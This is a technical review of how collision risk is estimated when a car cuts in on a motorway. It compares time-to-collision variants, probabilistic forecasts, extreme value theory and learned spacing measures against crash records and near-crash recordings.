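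Taking the maximum collision probability over time, as the 2022 measure does, can understate the total. Suppose one predicted path has probability 0.2 and hits the ego vehicle after 2 seconds, another has probability 0.1 and hits it after 4 seconds, and the two never overlap the ego vehicle at the same instant. The maximum at any instant is 0.2, but the total probability of a collision is 0.3. Adding the probabilities from every time step overstates the total, because overlapping outlines stay overlapped for many steps and the same collision is counted repeatedly. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (2025) avoids both errors by defining its target as the total probability of all paths that touch the ego vehicle at any time.

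*Risk-Based Filtering of Valuable Driving Situations in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) gives less weight to collisions forecast further ahead, using an assumed rate at which drivers escape them. This is sensible for ranking situations, but the result depends on the assumed escape rate as well as the forecast.

### Occupancy maps and reachable sets

An occupancy map divides the road into small cells and gives the probability that each cell will be occupied at each future moment. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles from Spatio-Temporal Probabilistic Occupancy Heatmaps* (2025) uses such maps to estimate the collision risk along an automated vehicle's path. Because the maps don't depend on a list of manoeuvres, they can represent a motorcycle riding between lanes as easily as an ordinary lane change.

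However, a map of separate cells does not show which cells one vehicle would fill at the same time. Suppose the 30 percent cut-in would fill ten cells of the ego vehicle's path, so each has a probability of 0.30. The probability that any of them is filled is also 0.30, because all ten fill together or not at all. Adding the ten probabilities gives 3, which is impossible. Treating them as independent gives 0.97, which would be correct if they came from ten unrelated vehicles. The result can therefore depend as much on the rule for combining cells as on the forecast.

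A reachable set contains every position that a vehicle could physically reach by a given time. If the sets of two vehicles never meet, a collision is impossible. Checking only a list of likely futures does not give this guarantee. On a motorway, however, the sets nearly always meet. A car level with the ego vehicle in the next lane, with 1.7 m between their sides, could touch it in 1.3 seconds by accelerating sideways at 2 m/s², so every car alongside would count as a threat. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* that such methods are too conservative and can produce false alarms.

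One remedy is to give each reachable position a probability. In *Prediction-Based Reachability Analysis for Collision Risk Assessment on Highways*, Wang, Li and colleagues forecast a distribution of accelerations, use it to calculate the probability of each position and speed, and add up the probabilities wherever the vehicles overlap. The guarantee then no longer holds, because the result depends on the forecast accelerations.

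### PRISMA: a probability from driving data

de Gelder, Adjenughwure and colleagues (2023), in *PRISMA*, propose a recipe for deriving risk measures, which is separate from the roadside framework PRISA. It expresses the risk as

$$
P(C \mid x) = \int P(C \mid x, y)\, p(y \mid x)\, dy
$$

where $C$ is a crash or other chosen event, $x$ describes the present situation and $y$ describes what happens next. For car-following, $x$ might hold the ego vehicle's speed and its gap to the leader, while $y$ holds the leader's speed over the next five seconds.

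After choosing these variables, the analyst estimates from recorded traffic how likely each future is, given the present. Kernel density estimation does this by placing a small bump of probability on each recorded case and adding the bumps, so the analyst need not assume a particular shape such as a normal distribution. Next, the analyst simulates many futures for each of a set of present situations, using a model of the ego driver or the automated driving system. The share of simulations that end in a crash gives the crash probability for that situation. These simulations are too slow to run in a moving car, so the analyst finally fits a regression to their results, which estimates the crash probability for any situation.

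A PRISMA probability can include the ego driver's response, which the 0.30 in the worked example leaves out. If the probability of a cut-in is 0.30 and one driver in 20 would react too late, the crash probability is 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015. A warning system needs the 0.30 to determine that the driver must act, while an analyst estimating how many crashes to expect needs the 0.015.

PRISMA has been tested only on conflicts along the road. Given the assumptions of an earlier probability measure, the method reproduced that measure's results. The researchers then derived a new measure from recordings of US motorway traffic and checked that it rose and fell as expected. They say that an objective comparison with other measures is very difficult, if not impossible, because nobody knows the true risk. They leave sideways conflicts to future work. Applying the method to cut-ins would mean adding at least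 a sideways position and a sideways speed to $x$, and kernel density estimation needs much more data with each added variable.

### Rare manoeuvres and average error

Developers commonly train forecasting models to reduce the average distance between the forecast path and the actual one, but collision risk depends on rare behaviour (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*). Cars on a motorway drive straight most of the time, so a model can score well on average and still forecast lane changes poorly.

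Wu and colleagues compared models by their typical position error 50 video frames ahead. On the highD recordings, assuming constant speed gave an error of 1.12 m. Six of the seven earlier learned models did worse, with errors from 1.56 to 3.41 m, even though a constant-speed forecast cannot predict a lane change that has not begun. On older recordings of American motorways, every learned model beat constant speed. Wu and colleagues' own model was the most accurate on both, with an error of 0.41 m on highD. However, it predicts several possible futures and was scored only on the one closest to what happened, which a car cannot know in advance.

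Their training method also casts doubt on the distribution of TTC, which depends directly on the probabilities the model assigns to its predicted futures. The printed formula rewards the model when one of these futures is close to the actual path and when all of them are close on average. It has no term for the probabilities, so nothing in it makes them match how often each future occurs.

Forecasting errors also grow in dangerous situations. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios*, tested MTR, then a leading forecasting model. The average error of its best predicted path rose from 0.516 in ordinary traffic to 1.940 in dangerous scenes from a driving simulator. They argue that widely used public datasets leave out hazards, so models trained on them predict "friendlier" driving than actually occurs. The comparison doesn't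 isolate that cause, because the researchers retrained MTR on dangerous scenes before testing it on them, but it does show that such scenes are hard to forecast even after that training.

In about 97.5 percent of the highD samples, the car keeps its lane. A model trained on all of them predicted lane keeping almost perfectly but missed more lane changes than a model trained on equal numbers of the three manoeuvres. The 2022 measure therefore uses the balanced model, which was about 95 percent accurate on a similarly balanced test, although it predicts more lane changes that do not happen.

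Balanced training also distorts the probabilities. Two thirds of the balanced samples were lane changes, compared with 2.5 percent in the recordings. If the model's probabilities are correct for the balanced mix, Bayes' rule implies that a car given a 90 percent chance of changing lanes has a chance of about 10 percent in ordinary traffic, and a stated 30 percent becomes about half a percent. The correction takes one line of code, but the published risk formula omits it. Choosing a threshold on simulated cut-ins would hide the problem.

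### Whether the probabilities are right

A forecast is well calibrated if events given a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, 2026) measured calibration for lane-change forecasts in the highD recordings. Its model updates its probabilities with every video frame. The model's accuracy in telling lane changes from lane keeping fell from 98.6 percent for predictions 3 seconds ahead to 95.2 percent at 4 seconds and 89.2 percent at 6.

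The average gap between the predicted probability of a lane change and the observed frequency was 5.6 percentage points. It fell to 2.2 after the researchers adjusted the probabilities with a correction fitted to separate data. The uncorrected model's error was larger than average for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.4, where lane changes happened much more often than predicted. The 0.30 in the worked example falls in this range, so a system that used such a model uncorrected would underestimate the chance that the slowly drifting car will change lanes.

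Those figures also come from a balanced mix of lane changes and lane keeping. Lane changes are rare in ordinary traffic, so the model would tend to overstate their probability there, and the correction would need to be refitted. The study measures calibration only for lane changes, so it does not show whether predicted collision probabilities match how often collisions occur.

*CoSel* tests predicted collision probabilities in simulated towns that were not in the forecasting model's training data. Where the predicted risk for a vehicle at constant speed was 0.35, the collision frequency was 0.24. The model overestimated the risk by nearly half, which is safer than underestimating it but causes needless braking. This figure from simulated towns may not carry over to motorway cut-ins.

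*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) cites several studies of other planning systems in which collisions were also much rarer than the planners' probability limits implied. It describes the opposite problem too, probability dilution, in which greater uncertainty makes a risky path look safer because the forecast spreads probability beyond the area of overlap.

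The running example shows both effects. The table gives the probability that the cars overlap when the ego vehicle draws level, assuming the other car's sideways position is normally distributed. The forecast centres on the middle of the next lane in one case and the middle of the ego lane in the other.

| Standard deviation of the sideways forecast | Car expected to stay in its lane | Car expected in the ego vehicle's path |
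|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.03% | over 99.9% |
| 1 m | 4.5% | 93% |
| 2 m | 19% | 63% |

A wide spread raises the estimated risk from the harmless car and lowers it for the dangerous one. Even the narrowest spread in the table implies a collision in about one of every 3,000 ordinary overtakings, which is far too many. The error is in the tail of the normal distribution, where there are few recordings to correct it. It would barely change an average calibration score, but the tail determines how often a sensitive alarm sounds in normal traffic.

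### Drivers who react to the ego vehicle

Whether another driver cuts in depends partly on what the ego vehicle does. If the ego vehicle slows and opens a gap, a car in the next lane is more likely to move into it, though the cut-in is also less dangerous. If the ego vehicle speeds up, the other driver may wait. Using a single forecast for all of the ego vehicle's possible plans ignores this effect.

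Wu and colleagues respond with a model that takes a candidate path for the ego vehicle as input and forecasts the surrounding traffic separately for each candidate. They tried three assumptions about the ego vehicle. The average error was 0.57 m when they held its latest acceleration and rate of turn constant, and 0.42 m when they used averages over the recent past.

This helps only if the model has learned how drivers respond to one another. During training, it receives the ego vehicle's future path from the recording. Drivers often held a steady speed because nobody cut in, and braked because somebody did. The model can therefore learn that steady speed goes with an absence of cut-ins, even though holding a steady speed does not stop other drivers from cutting in. Given a candidate path at constant speed, it may then forecast a low chance of a cut-in even when one is about to happen and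 a warning would help. Low forecast error on recordings cannot rule this out, because the test recordings contain the same pattern. A test in which the ego vehicle departs from what the recorded driver did would be more informative.

### A risk formula designed apart from the forecaster

Li and colleagues also object that researchers usually design the forecaster and the risk formula separately. A more accurate forecaster does not necessarily give better risk estimates, and a formula that suits one forecaster may not suit its replacement. The second point is supported by the 400 simulated cut-ins, where the best alarm threshold was 50 J with assumed accelerations and 100 J with learned forecasts. Anyone who replaces the forecaster therefore has to set the threshold again.

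*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) tested forecasters on recordings of real scenes and found that a lower average error did not necessarily improve planning. Training the forecaster to give better-calibrated confidence levels raised the share of successful plans when the improvement in calibration was large, but it also made paths and travel times moderately longer. A forecaster trained this way still uses no crash data, but its confidence levels suit a risk formula that treats them as probabilities.

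Li and colleagues avoid forecasting by training a model to rank moments by danger, using three kinds of comparison. A moment closer to impact should score higher than an earlier one in the same crash or near-crash, a moment from a dangerous event should score higher than one from ordinary driving, and a situation should score higher after the researchers shorten the gap or raise the closing speed. The score has no natural unit, so it cannot express a probability, such as a 30 percent chance of a collision in 4 seconds. Their tests compare it with extrapolated measures and with the Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure, which learns normal spacing from ordinary driving, but not with any forecast-based measure, so they do not directly test the objection to forecasting.

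## Agreement with crash records

Analysts can check these measures against crash records, which do not depend on a researcher's simulation. If a measure tracks risk, the places where it flags many dangerous moments should also have many crashes. For each road segment, analysts divide the number of flagged moments by the amount of driving observed there, and the number of reported crashes by the segment's traffic. They then calculate the correlation between the two rates. A correlation of 1 means the rates lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

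### The Ann Arbor test of 2D-TTC

Guo and colleagues ran this test on 2D-TTC, which extrapolates both vehicles' motion along and across the road. They took risky moments from the same 98 instrumented cars in Ann Arbor, recorded in April 2013, and crashes from Michigan's public records. They selected 75 highway segments with complete traffic data and assigned each GPS point and crash to the nearest road within 10 m. This gave them 1,472 lane changes, 1,025 rear-end crashes and 336 sideswipes.

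A GPS point counted as risky if 2D-TTC was below a threshold at that moment. At ten points a second, a conflict lasting two seconds added 20 to the count. For each segment $i$, the two rates were

$$
RiskRate_i = \frac{\text{risky GPS points}_i}{\text{GPS points}_i}, \qquad CrashRate_i = \frac{\text{crashes}_i}{\text{average daily traffic}_i}
$$

The researchers repeated the calculation for thresholds 0.1 seconds apart and reported the threshold with the highest correlation. The last two columns below are calculated from the correlations and the number of segments.

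| Risks and crashes compared | Best threshold (s) | Correlation | Share of variance | 95% interval for the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 3.3 | 0.36 | 13% | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| Sideswipe | 5.0 | 0.51 | 26% | 0.32 to 0.66 |
| Both together | 3.3 | 0.46 | 21% | 0.26 to 0.62 |

The sideswipe correlation is the strongest of the three, as expected for a measure tested on lane changes. At 0.51, it accounts for about a quarter of the variance in crash rates between segments. The intervals overlap substantially, so the data do not firmly establish that the measure works better for sideswipes than for rear-end crashes.

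Chance probably lowered these correlations. If a fifth of the roughly 20 lane changes per segment contained a conflict, as in the full data set, each segment's risk rate was based on about four events. Sideswipe crashes averaged 4.5 per segment. Chance alone makes counts that small vary by about half their size, so even a perfect measure of risk would have had a correlation well below 1. The crash rate also isn't adjusted for segment length, so a 2 km segment gets twice the rate of an equally safe 1 km segment.

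Choosing the threshold on the same data, however, inflates the correlation, because the highest of many correlations is partly due to chance. If the researchers tried 50 thresholds, the strictest correction would multiply each p-value by 50. This would raise the rear-end result from 0.0015 to 0.075, above the usual 0.05 cutoff, while the sideswipe result would remain clearly significant. This correction is too strict, because neighbouring thresholds flag nearly the same moments, but a fair estimate of the correlations would need data from a second set of roads.

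More importantly, Guo and colleagues did not run the same test on lane-bound TTC. A segment beside a busy ramp has denser traffic, more lane changes and more crashes, so almost any measure that rises in dense traffic would correlate with crashes. If lane-bound TTC had a correlation of 0.45 with sideswipes, the second dimension would have added little, whereas a correlation of 0.1 would have made a strong case for 2D-TTC. The test shows that 2D-TTC is related to crash risk, but not how much of that relation comes from the sideways motion.

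The data also fit cut-ins imperfectly. The instrumented cars made the lane changes themselves, so most of the risk they recorded was to the driver changing lanes, not the driver being cut off. The cameras' narrow view may also explain why the best sideswipe threshold is as long as 5 seconds. The cameras captured a car in the next lane only when it was well ahead, and a sideswipe was then usually still some seconds away.

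Agreement with crash records across places also doesn't show that a measure can warn a driver in time. Post-encroachment time (PET) is known too late to give any warning, but a count of low PET values could still rank the segments correctly.

### Hard braking, tested on a larger scale

*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to hard braking on more than 160,000 road segments in California and Virginia. Phones connected to Google's Android Auto supplied the braking events for September 2025, and the two states supplied ten years of police-reported crashes, about 1.7 million in all. The main attraction of hard-braking data is that it covers more of the road network, since segments with a hard-braking event outnumbered segments with a crash by 18 to 1.

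The researchers fitted a negative binomial regression, a standard model for crash counts that allows more variation than a Poisson distribution, and controlled for road type, number of lanes, ramps and curvature. The hard-braking rate was a significant predictor in both states, with a coefficient of 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the rate entered the model as a natural logarithm, doubling it corresponds to about 17 percent more crashes per mile driven in Virginia and 1.4 percent more in California. With this many road segments, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant.

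Ramps mattered much more. In Virginia, segments with a ramp had about 1.7 times the crash rate of comparable segments without one, and in California 3.5 times. The researchers suggest merging, weaving and lane changes as reasons. They give the example of a 100 m stretch in California between an on-ramp from another freeway and an off-ramp back to it, where the hard-braking rate was more than 70 times the state's freeway average and more than 80 crashes had occurred in ten years. This supports the idea that lane changes are a large part of motorway risk, although the model does not separate them from other effects of ramps.

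Hard-braking events are identified from one car slowing sharply, without data on a second vehicle, the gap or the lane, yet they correlate with crashes across two states. An earlier study in Ann Arbor, *Can Data Generated by Connected Vehicles Enhance Safety?* (2017), similarly found that junctions where drivers' speeds and accelerations varied more tended to have more crashes, particularly junctions with traffic lights. A surrogate measure can therefore correlate with crashes across locations fairly easily, so such a correlation is weak evidence for any particular formula.

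The tenfold difference between the two states' coefficients also makes it hard to estimate the number of crashes from a count of events. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that surrogate measures can reliably rank severity but not estimate absolute risk, because their correlation with crashes changes with the setting, the threshold and the study design.

### Conflicts at motorway exits

Motorway exits would be a good place to test a two-dimensional measure, because drivers have to change lanes there within a short distance. In *Two-dimensional ETTC–labeled longitudinal and lateral conflicts*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used drones to film the last 600 m before 12 exits on two mountain expressways in southern China, recording 212 hours of video and 9,876 complete vehicle paths. They had no crash records that matched the traffic data in time, so they used conflicts in place of crashes.

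Their measure, extended time-to-collision (ETTC), is the shortest distance between two vehicles divided by the rate at which that distance shrinks, the same idea as Anticipated Collision Time. They describe this as the distance between the vehicles' outlines, but the printed formula includes vehicle lengths and no widths, so it cannot give the true gap between two cars side by side. They counted an ETTC below 4 seconds as a conflict. They also counted hard braking by a leader while its follower held its speed or accelerated.

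The study counted 5,243 conflicts along the road and 3,735 lateral ones. Severe conflicts were concentrated in the last 200 m before the exit. Lateral conflicts lasted 1.53 seconds on average, against 1.08 for conflicts along the road. The researchers also conclude that lateral conflicts came closer to collision, but their percentiles barely differ. The most severe 15 percent were below 1.38 seconds for conflicts along the road and 1.41 seconds for lateral ones.

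The 4-second threshold was justified by a comparison with 37 near misses reviewed by hand. It caught 36 of them (97.3 percent), while thresholds of 2 to 3 seconds missed 15 to 30 percent. But the criteria for a near miss included any sideways acceleration above 0.07 g, about 0.7 m/s². A smooth lane change completed in 5.5 seconds exceeds that, so some of the 37 may have been ordinary lane changes. The full set of conflicts was also about 240 times as large as the set of near misses.

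The researchers then trained several machine-learning models on 30 seconds of traffic data to predict whether a conflict would occur in the following period. The best model, a set of decision trees, found 84 percent of lateral conflicts with a false alarm rate of 0.9 percent, and 76 percent of longitudinal conflicts with a rate of 2.8 percent. One set of surrogate measures can therefore predict another. The paper calls this task crash risk prediction, but the relation between these measures and crashes at those exits remains untested.

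### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory estimates the expected number of crashes without crash records, whereas correlation requires those records and produces a ranking. Hydrologists use the theory to estimate floods larger than any on record from each year's highest water level. Road safety researchers use near misses in the same way to estimate crashes. According to *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018), Songchitruksa and Tarko introduced this approach in 2006, using PET to estimate right-angle crashes at urban junctions.

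The most common version is called block maxima:

1. The analyst divides the data into blocks, which may be periods of time or single encounters, and keeps the lowest TTC in each.
2. The analyst puts a minus sign in front of each value, so that larger means more dangerous. A TTC of 2 seconds becomes −2, and a crash is any value of 0 or more.
3. The analyst fits a generalised extreme value distribution to these numbers, and reads off the probability that a block reaches zero.

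The distribution and the resulting crash probability per block are

$$
G(x) = \exp\left\{-\left[1 + \xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}, \qquad R = 1 - G(0)
$$

where $\mu$ sets the location of the distribution, $\sigma$ its spread and $\xi$ the shape of its tail. The probability that a block ends in a crash, multiplied by the number of blocks in a year, gives a yearly crash estimate. A second version, peaks over threshold, keeps every value beyond a chosen threshold instead of one per block, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses it on simulated traffic, and cites earlier work in which extreme value theory predicted crash frequency more accurately than regression on conflict counts. Abdel-Aty and colleagues describe the usual input as a few hours to a few days of video.

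The practical gain is that the analyst no longer has to assume a fixed ratio of crashes to conflicts. In exchange, as *Road safety of passing maneuvers* points out, the method assumes that the process is smooth enough to extrapolate beyond anything in the data. The estimate can depend heavily on the shape of the tail. Suppose the lowest TTC in a road's cut-ins follows the distribution with $\mu = -3$ and $\sigma = 0.4$ seconds, so that a typical encounter bottoms out at about 3 seconds:

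| Shape $\xi$ | Expected crashes per 100,000 cut-ins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55 |
| −0.05 | 8 |
| −0.1 | 0.1 |
| −0.15 | 0 |

With the last shape, the distribution ends before reaching zero, so a crash is impossible. All four curves look nearly alike around 3 seconds, where almost all the data would be.

The choice of measure matters more for extrapolating to crashes than for a correlation test, because extrapolation needs a measure that reaches zero when the vehicles touch. 2D-TTC reaches zero in every kind of contact. Lane-bound TTC is infinite when two cars collide side by side at equal speed, so an extrapolation from it would leave out those sideswipes.

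A deeper objection to the smoothness assumption is that extrapolation fails to the extent that crashes come from a separate group of drivers who are rare in the data, rather than being the far end of ordinary near misses. In the running example, 2D-TTC never drops below 3 seconds for a driver who starts braking after one second, but it falls to zero for a driver who is looking at a phone. If one driver in 10,000 is looking at a phone, there will be 10 crashes per 100,000 cut-ins whatever the tail of the attentive drivers' distribution looks like, and a recording of a few hundred cut-ins will probably contain no such driver.

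### Near misses recorded by automated cars

Anis, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, applied block maxima to 20-second recordings from Waymo's automated cars at six urban sites, two each in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. They treated each pair of vehicles on a collision course as a block and kept the pair's lowest two-dimensional TTC, calculated assuming constant acceleration and steering angle. This gave 422 blocks, between 45 and 108 per site.

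With so few values per site, the researchers fitted the two sites in each city together. Each site has its own parameters, but the model pulls them towards a common distribution. The location and spread also vary with the vehicles' speeds and accelerations. This model scored 6 to 11 percent lower than a simpler one with neither feature on a standard measure of fit and complexity, where lower is better. The tail remained uncertain. For one San Francisco site, the 95 percent interval for the shape parameter ran from 0.20 to 0.92, several times wider than the whole range in the table above.

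Waymo removed locations and dates from the data, so nobody can match the sites to crash records. The researchers instead held back some near misses and compared the number below each TTC value with the number their model expected. Summed over the six sites, the results were:

| Lowest TTC below | Expected | Observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 s | 83.3 | 76 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 s | 22.4 | 15 | 1.5 |
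| 0.2 s | 4.8 | 2 | 2.4 |

The overestimate grows as TTC approaches zero, the range used to estimate crashes. Only two encounters fell below 0.2 seconds, so the last ratio could easily be due to chance, but the trend is a problem for a method meant to extrapolate. The overestimate may arise partly because the model treats each vehicle as a circle, so two cars that pass safely side by side can get a very low TTC. A few such errors hardly affect an average, but they fall in the tail that determines the crash estimate.

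In a second study from the same group, *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025) replaced the circles with rectangles. They used Argoverse 2 recordings from 10 junctions and 18 stretches of Biscayne Boulevard in Miami, and included near misses with kerbs and medians. They inspected the scenes with the lowest TTC values to check that the closeness was real.

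The model was fitted to 70 percent of the blocks and tested on how well it picked out the severe ones among the rest. The score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen severe block above a randomly chosen milder one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For interactions between vehicles, the score was 0.89 on the stretches of road and 0.82 at junctions. For interactions with kerbs and medians, it was 0.79 and 0.75.

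These scores are less impressive than they look because the model's inputs include the vehicles' relative speed and distance at the moment of the lowest TTC, and TTC is largely distance divided by closing speed. A model with that information should be able to distinguish low values from high ones. The model again predicted too many of the most severe near misses.

The Miami corridor has crash records, but their locations were too imprecise to match to the recorded near misses. Argoverse 2 was also deliberately weighted towards unusual and busy scenes, so scaling its near-miss rate up to a year would exaggerate the number of crashes. The output is therefore intended as a measure of how crash-prone the extreme conflicts are, not as a prediction of observed crashes.

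## Warning tests on recorded crashes and near-crashes

Counting risky moments can identify dangerous roads, but it doesn't show whether an alarm would reach a driver in time. Researchers test this by replaying recordings of real crashes and near-crashes. They compute a measure at every recorded instant, usually ten times a second, and note when it crosses an alarm threshold. Then they count the misses and false alarms and measure the lead times.

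In the smooth lane change described earlier, the cars collide after 4 seconds. With a threshold of 4 seconds, lane-bound TTC triggers a warning 1 second before impact, and 2D-TTC triggers one about 2.8 seconds before. A higher threshold would lengthen the lead time slightly for 2D-TTC but not for lane-bound TTC, and both would trigger warnings more often in harmless traffic. Lead times are therefore comparable only between measures that produce similar numbers of false alarms.

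### The recordings

The 100-Car study covered about 2 million miles of driving, and its event database holds 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes. The instruments recorded speeds, accelerations and radar distances, so computing a two-dimensional measure requires first reconstructing both vehicles' paths. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* does this and publishes the code. Only 180 events, 11 of them crashes, could be matched to a vehicle that the sensors had detected. The other vehicle was directly ahead or behind in 160 of these events and in an adjacent lane in 13, none of which were crashes.

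The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP2) was a later and much larger US naturalistic driving study. Its cars carried a forward radar only, and the same group has also reconstructed paths for its crashes and near-crashes. Cheng and colleagues used a third set, 658 crashes involving passenger cars from a Chinese accident database. After each crash, investigators reconstructed the paths for the last few seconds before impact.

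### Sixty-six near-crashes that TTC handled well

An early test with the reconstructed 100-Car data used 66 near-crashes that began with at least three calm seconds. The researchers counted any alarm in those first three seconds as false and any alarm in the three seconds before the closest approach as correct. For each measure, they chose the threshold that came closest to catching every near-crash without false alarms.

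| Measure | Threshold | Near-crashes caught (of 66) | False alarms (of 66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D-TTC | 4.2 s | 62 | 0 |
| Learned spacing measure | once in 17 encounters | 63 | 3 |
| Deceleration needed to avoid a crash | 0.45 m/s² | 61 | 5 |
| Gap as a share of stopping distance | 0.52 | 38 | 17 |

The learned spacing measure is the forerunner of the Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure, described below. It did no better than 2D-TTC here, and its alarms typically came later. But the test gives very little evidence about cut-ins, because only 2 of the 66 near-crashes involved a vehicle in an adjacent lane. Most were ordinary rear-end conflicts, which even lane-bound TTC handles well. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same events they used for scoring, which makes every measure in the table look better than it would on new events.

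One near-crash suggests how the measures might differ on a larger set of cut-ins. A vehicle merged into the lane ahead of the instrumented car, and the driver braked to avoid it. 2D-TTC never fell below 10.59 seconds, too high for any sensible threshold to trigger a warning. The learned measure gave no warning either, and only the required-deceleration measure did. The researchers attribute the learned measure's result to the driver's braking, which had already prevented an immediate conflict. That fairly describes the risk after the driver reacted, but a warning system is meant to help drivers who have not yet reacted.

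### The Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure

The Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure (GSSM) scores how unusually close vehicles are for their situation, without extrapolating their paths. It uses a neural network that learns from ordinary driving how much space vehicles normally keep in a given situation. Training requires no crash data or labels for risky moments, which removes the main obstacle to learning about rare events.

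In its basic form, the situation consists of the vehicles' sizes, speeds and headings and the direction in which the other vehicle lies. The network assumes that spacing follows a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the distance follows a normal curve, and estimates that curve's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for each situation. If $s$ is the present spacing and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution, the share of comparable encounters that are at least as close is

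$$
F = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln s - \mu}{\sigma}\right)
$$

and the score is $1 - F$, the share in which the vehicles keep further apart. The forerunner turned this into an intensity,

$$
n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1 - F)}
$$

which is the number of comparable encounters needed for an even chance that one of them is as close as this one.

Suppose half of all drivers in some situation keep more than 20 m away and $\sigma$ is 0.5. At 10 m, 92 percent of drivers would keep further away, and the intensity is 8. At 5 m, 99.7 percent would, and the intensity is about 250. The threshold of 17 in the table above corresponds to 8.3 m, so the alarm sounds for the closest 4 percent of spacings.

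Direction matters for cut-ins because a gap of 1.7 m is normal to a car in the next lane but extremely small to a car ahead at motorway speed. The network learns a separate distribution for each direction, so it can treat these cases differently without checking which lane the other car is in. It also scores cars that are not on a collision course, for which 2D-TTC is infinite.

*Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2026) tested GSSM on 2,591 crashes and near-crashes and compared it with four measures that extrapolate current motion: 2D-TTC, Anticipated Collision Time (ACT), Time Advantage and the Emergency Index. With instantaneous motion as its only input, GSSM scored 0.9 out of 1 for the area under the precision-recall curve. This area summarises precision (the share of alarms that are correct) over all levels of recall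 (the share of dangerous events that trigger an alarm).

The median warning came 2.6 seconds before the crash or near-crash. If the gap is closing at 10 m/s and the driver takes a second to react, 16 m remain when braking starts. Reducing the closing speed to zero in that distance takes about 3.1 m/s², which is firm braking but well within what a car can do.

GSSM warned more accurately and earlier than the baselines in rear-end, merging and turning events. The merging result matters most here because it concerns vehicles that arrive from the side. Giving the network more context improved the scores further. The direction of the other vehicle, the road surface and motion over the preceding second had the largest effects on the estimated risk.

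The main objection is that rare situations can be safe and common ones hazardous, a point made by Li and colleagues, whose own model ranks moments by danger. Cut-ins that leave short gaps are an example of a common hazard. In the German motorway recordings that Arsule and Shinde analysed, one cut-in in five left the follower with less than 0.7 seconds of headway. A network that learned from such traffic would rate those gaps as fairly ordinary, although a follower that close could not react in time if the new leader braked hard.

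The forerunner also illustrates the opposite problem. The researchers applied it to 13,364 lane changes on German motorways, using the thresholds from the 66 near-crashes. It and 2D-TTC together flagged 750 conflicts: 67 flagged by both, 18 by 2D-TTC alone and 665 by the forerunner alone. The researchers present this as wider coverage of sideways conflicts, which it may be. But a measure that flags the closest 4 percent of spacings will find conflicts in any traffic, however safe, and the recordings contain no crashes to help distinguish the dangerous cases among the 665 from those that were merely close.

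### One dimension against two, on 658 crashes

Cheng and colleagues compared 2D-TTC with one-dimensional TTC on the same crashes while testing evasive acceleration, the smallest constant relative acceleration that would prevent a collision. The Ann Arbor study of 2D-TTC did not make this comparison.

They set the thresholds so that every measure had the same number of false alarms. From five sets of recorded traffic in Germany, China and the United States, they extracted 44,180 encounters that looked like conflicts but ended without a crash. For each measure, they chose the threshold that flagged 10 percent of these, then stricter ones that flagged fewer. They then replayed the 658 crashes. An alarm counted only if it stayed on until the last instant before impact, so earlier alarms that had switched off did not count.

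| Measure | Median lead time, 10% of harmless conflicts flagged | 1% flagged | 0.5% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional TTC | 0.7 s | 0.4 s | 0.3 s |
| 2D-TTC | 1.5 s | 0.6 s | 0.5 s |
| ACT | 1.3 s | 0.5 s | 0.4 s |
| Modified Emergency Index | 1.2 s | 0.7 s | 0.6 s |
| Evasive acceleration | 1.8 s | 1.2 s | 1.1 s |

At the loosest threshold, adding the second dimension increases the lead time from 0.7 to 1.5 seconds. A driver who needs a second to react could not use the shorter warning and would have only half a second to act on the longer one. The gain shrinks to 0.2 seconds at the two stricter thresholds, because many harmless encounters also briefly have a short 2D-TTC.

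But the loosest threshold would alert drivers too often. The researchers estimate one alert every 11 minutes on motorways and every 3.8 minutes in towns. At the strictest threshold, the estimated intervals are about 220 and 77 minutes, which a driver might accept, but 2D-TTC then gives only half a second of warning. An automatic brake could still use a warning that short. If a 6 m gap is closing at 10 m/s, a TTC of 0.6 seconds, immediate braking at 8 m/s² would cut the impact speed to 2 m/s.

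The crashes include collisions at junctions and with pedestrians, where one-dimensional TTC does badly for reasons unrelated to lane changes. The table therefore supports adding sideways motion in general, but the gain for cut-ins alone could be larger or smaller.

In a second comparison, Cheng and colleagues examined how early these measures become informative. They calculated how much a measure's value at a given moment reduces the uncertainty about whether the encounter will end in a crash, on a scale where 100 percent means no uncertainty is left.

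| Time before impact | One-dimensional TTC | 2D-TTC | Evasive acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 s | 2% | 4% | 11% |
| 2.0 s | 9% | 16% | 33% |
| 1.0 s | 35% | 57% | 76% |
| 0.5 s | 45% | 86% | 92% |
| 0.1 s | 31% | 97% | 99% |

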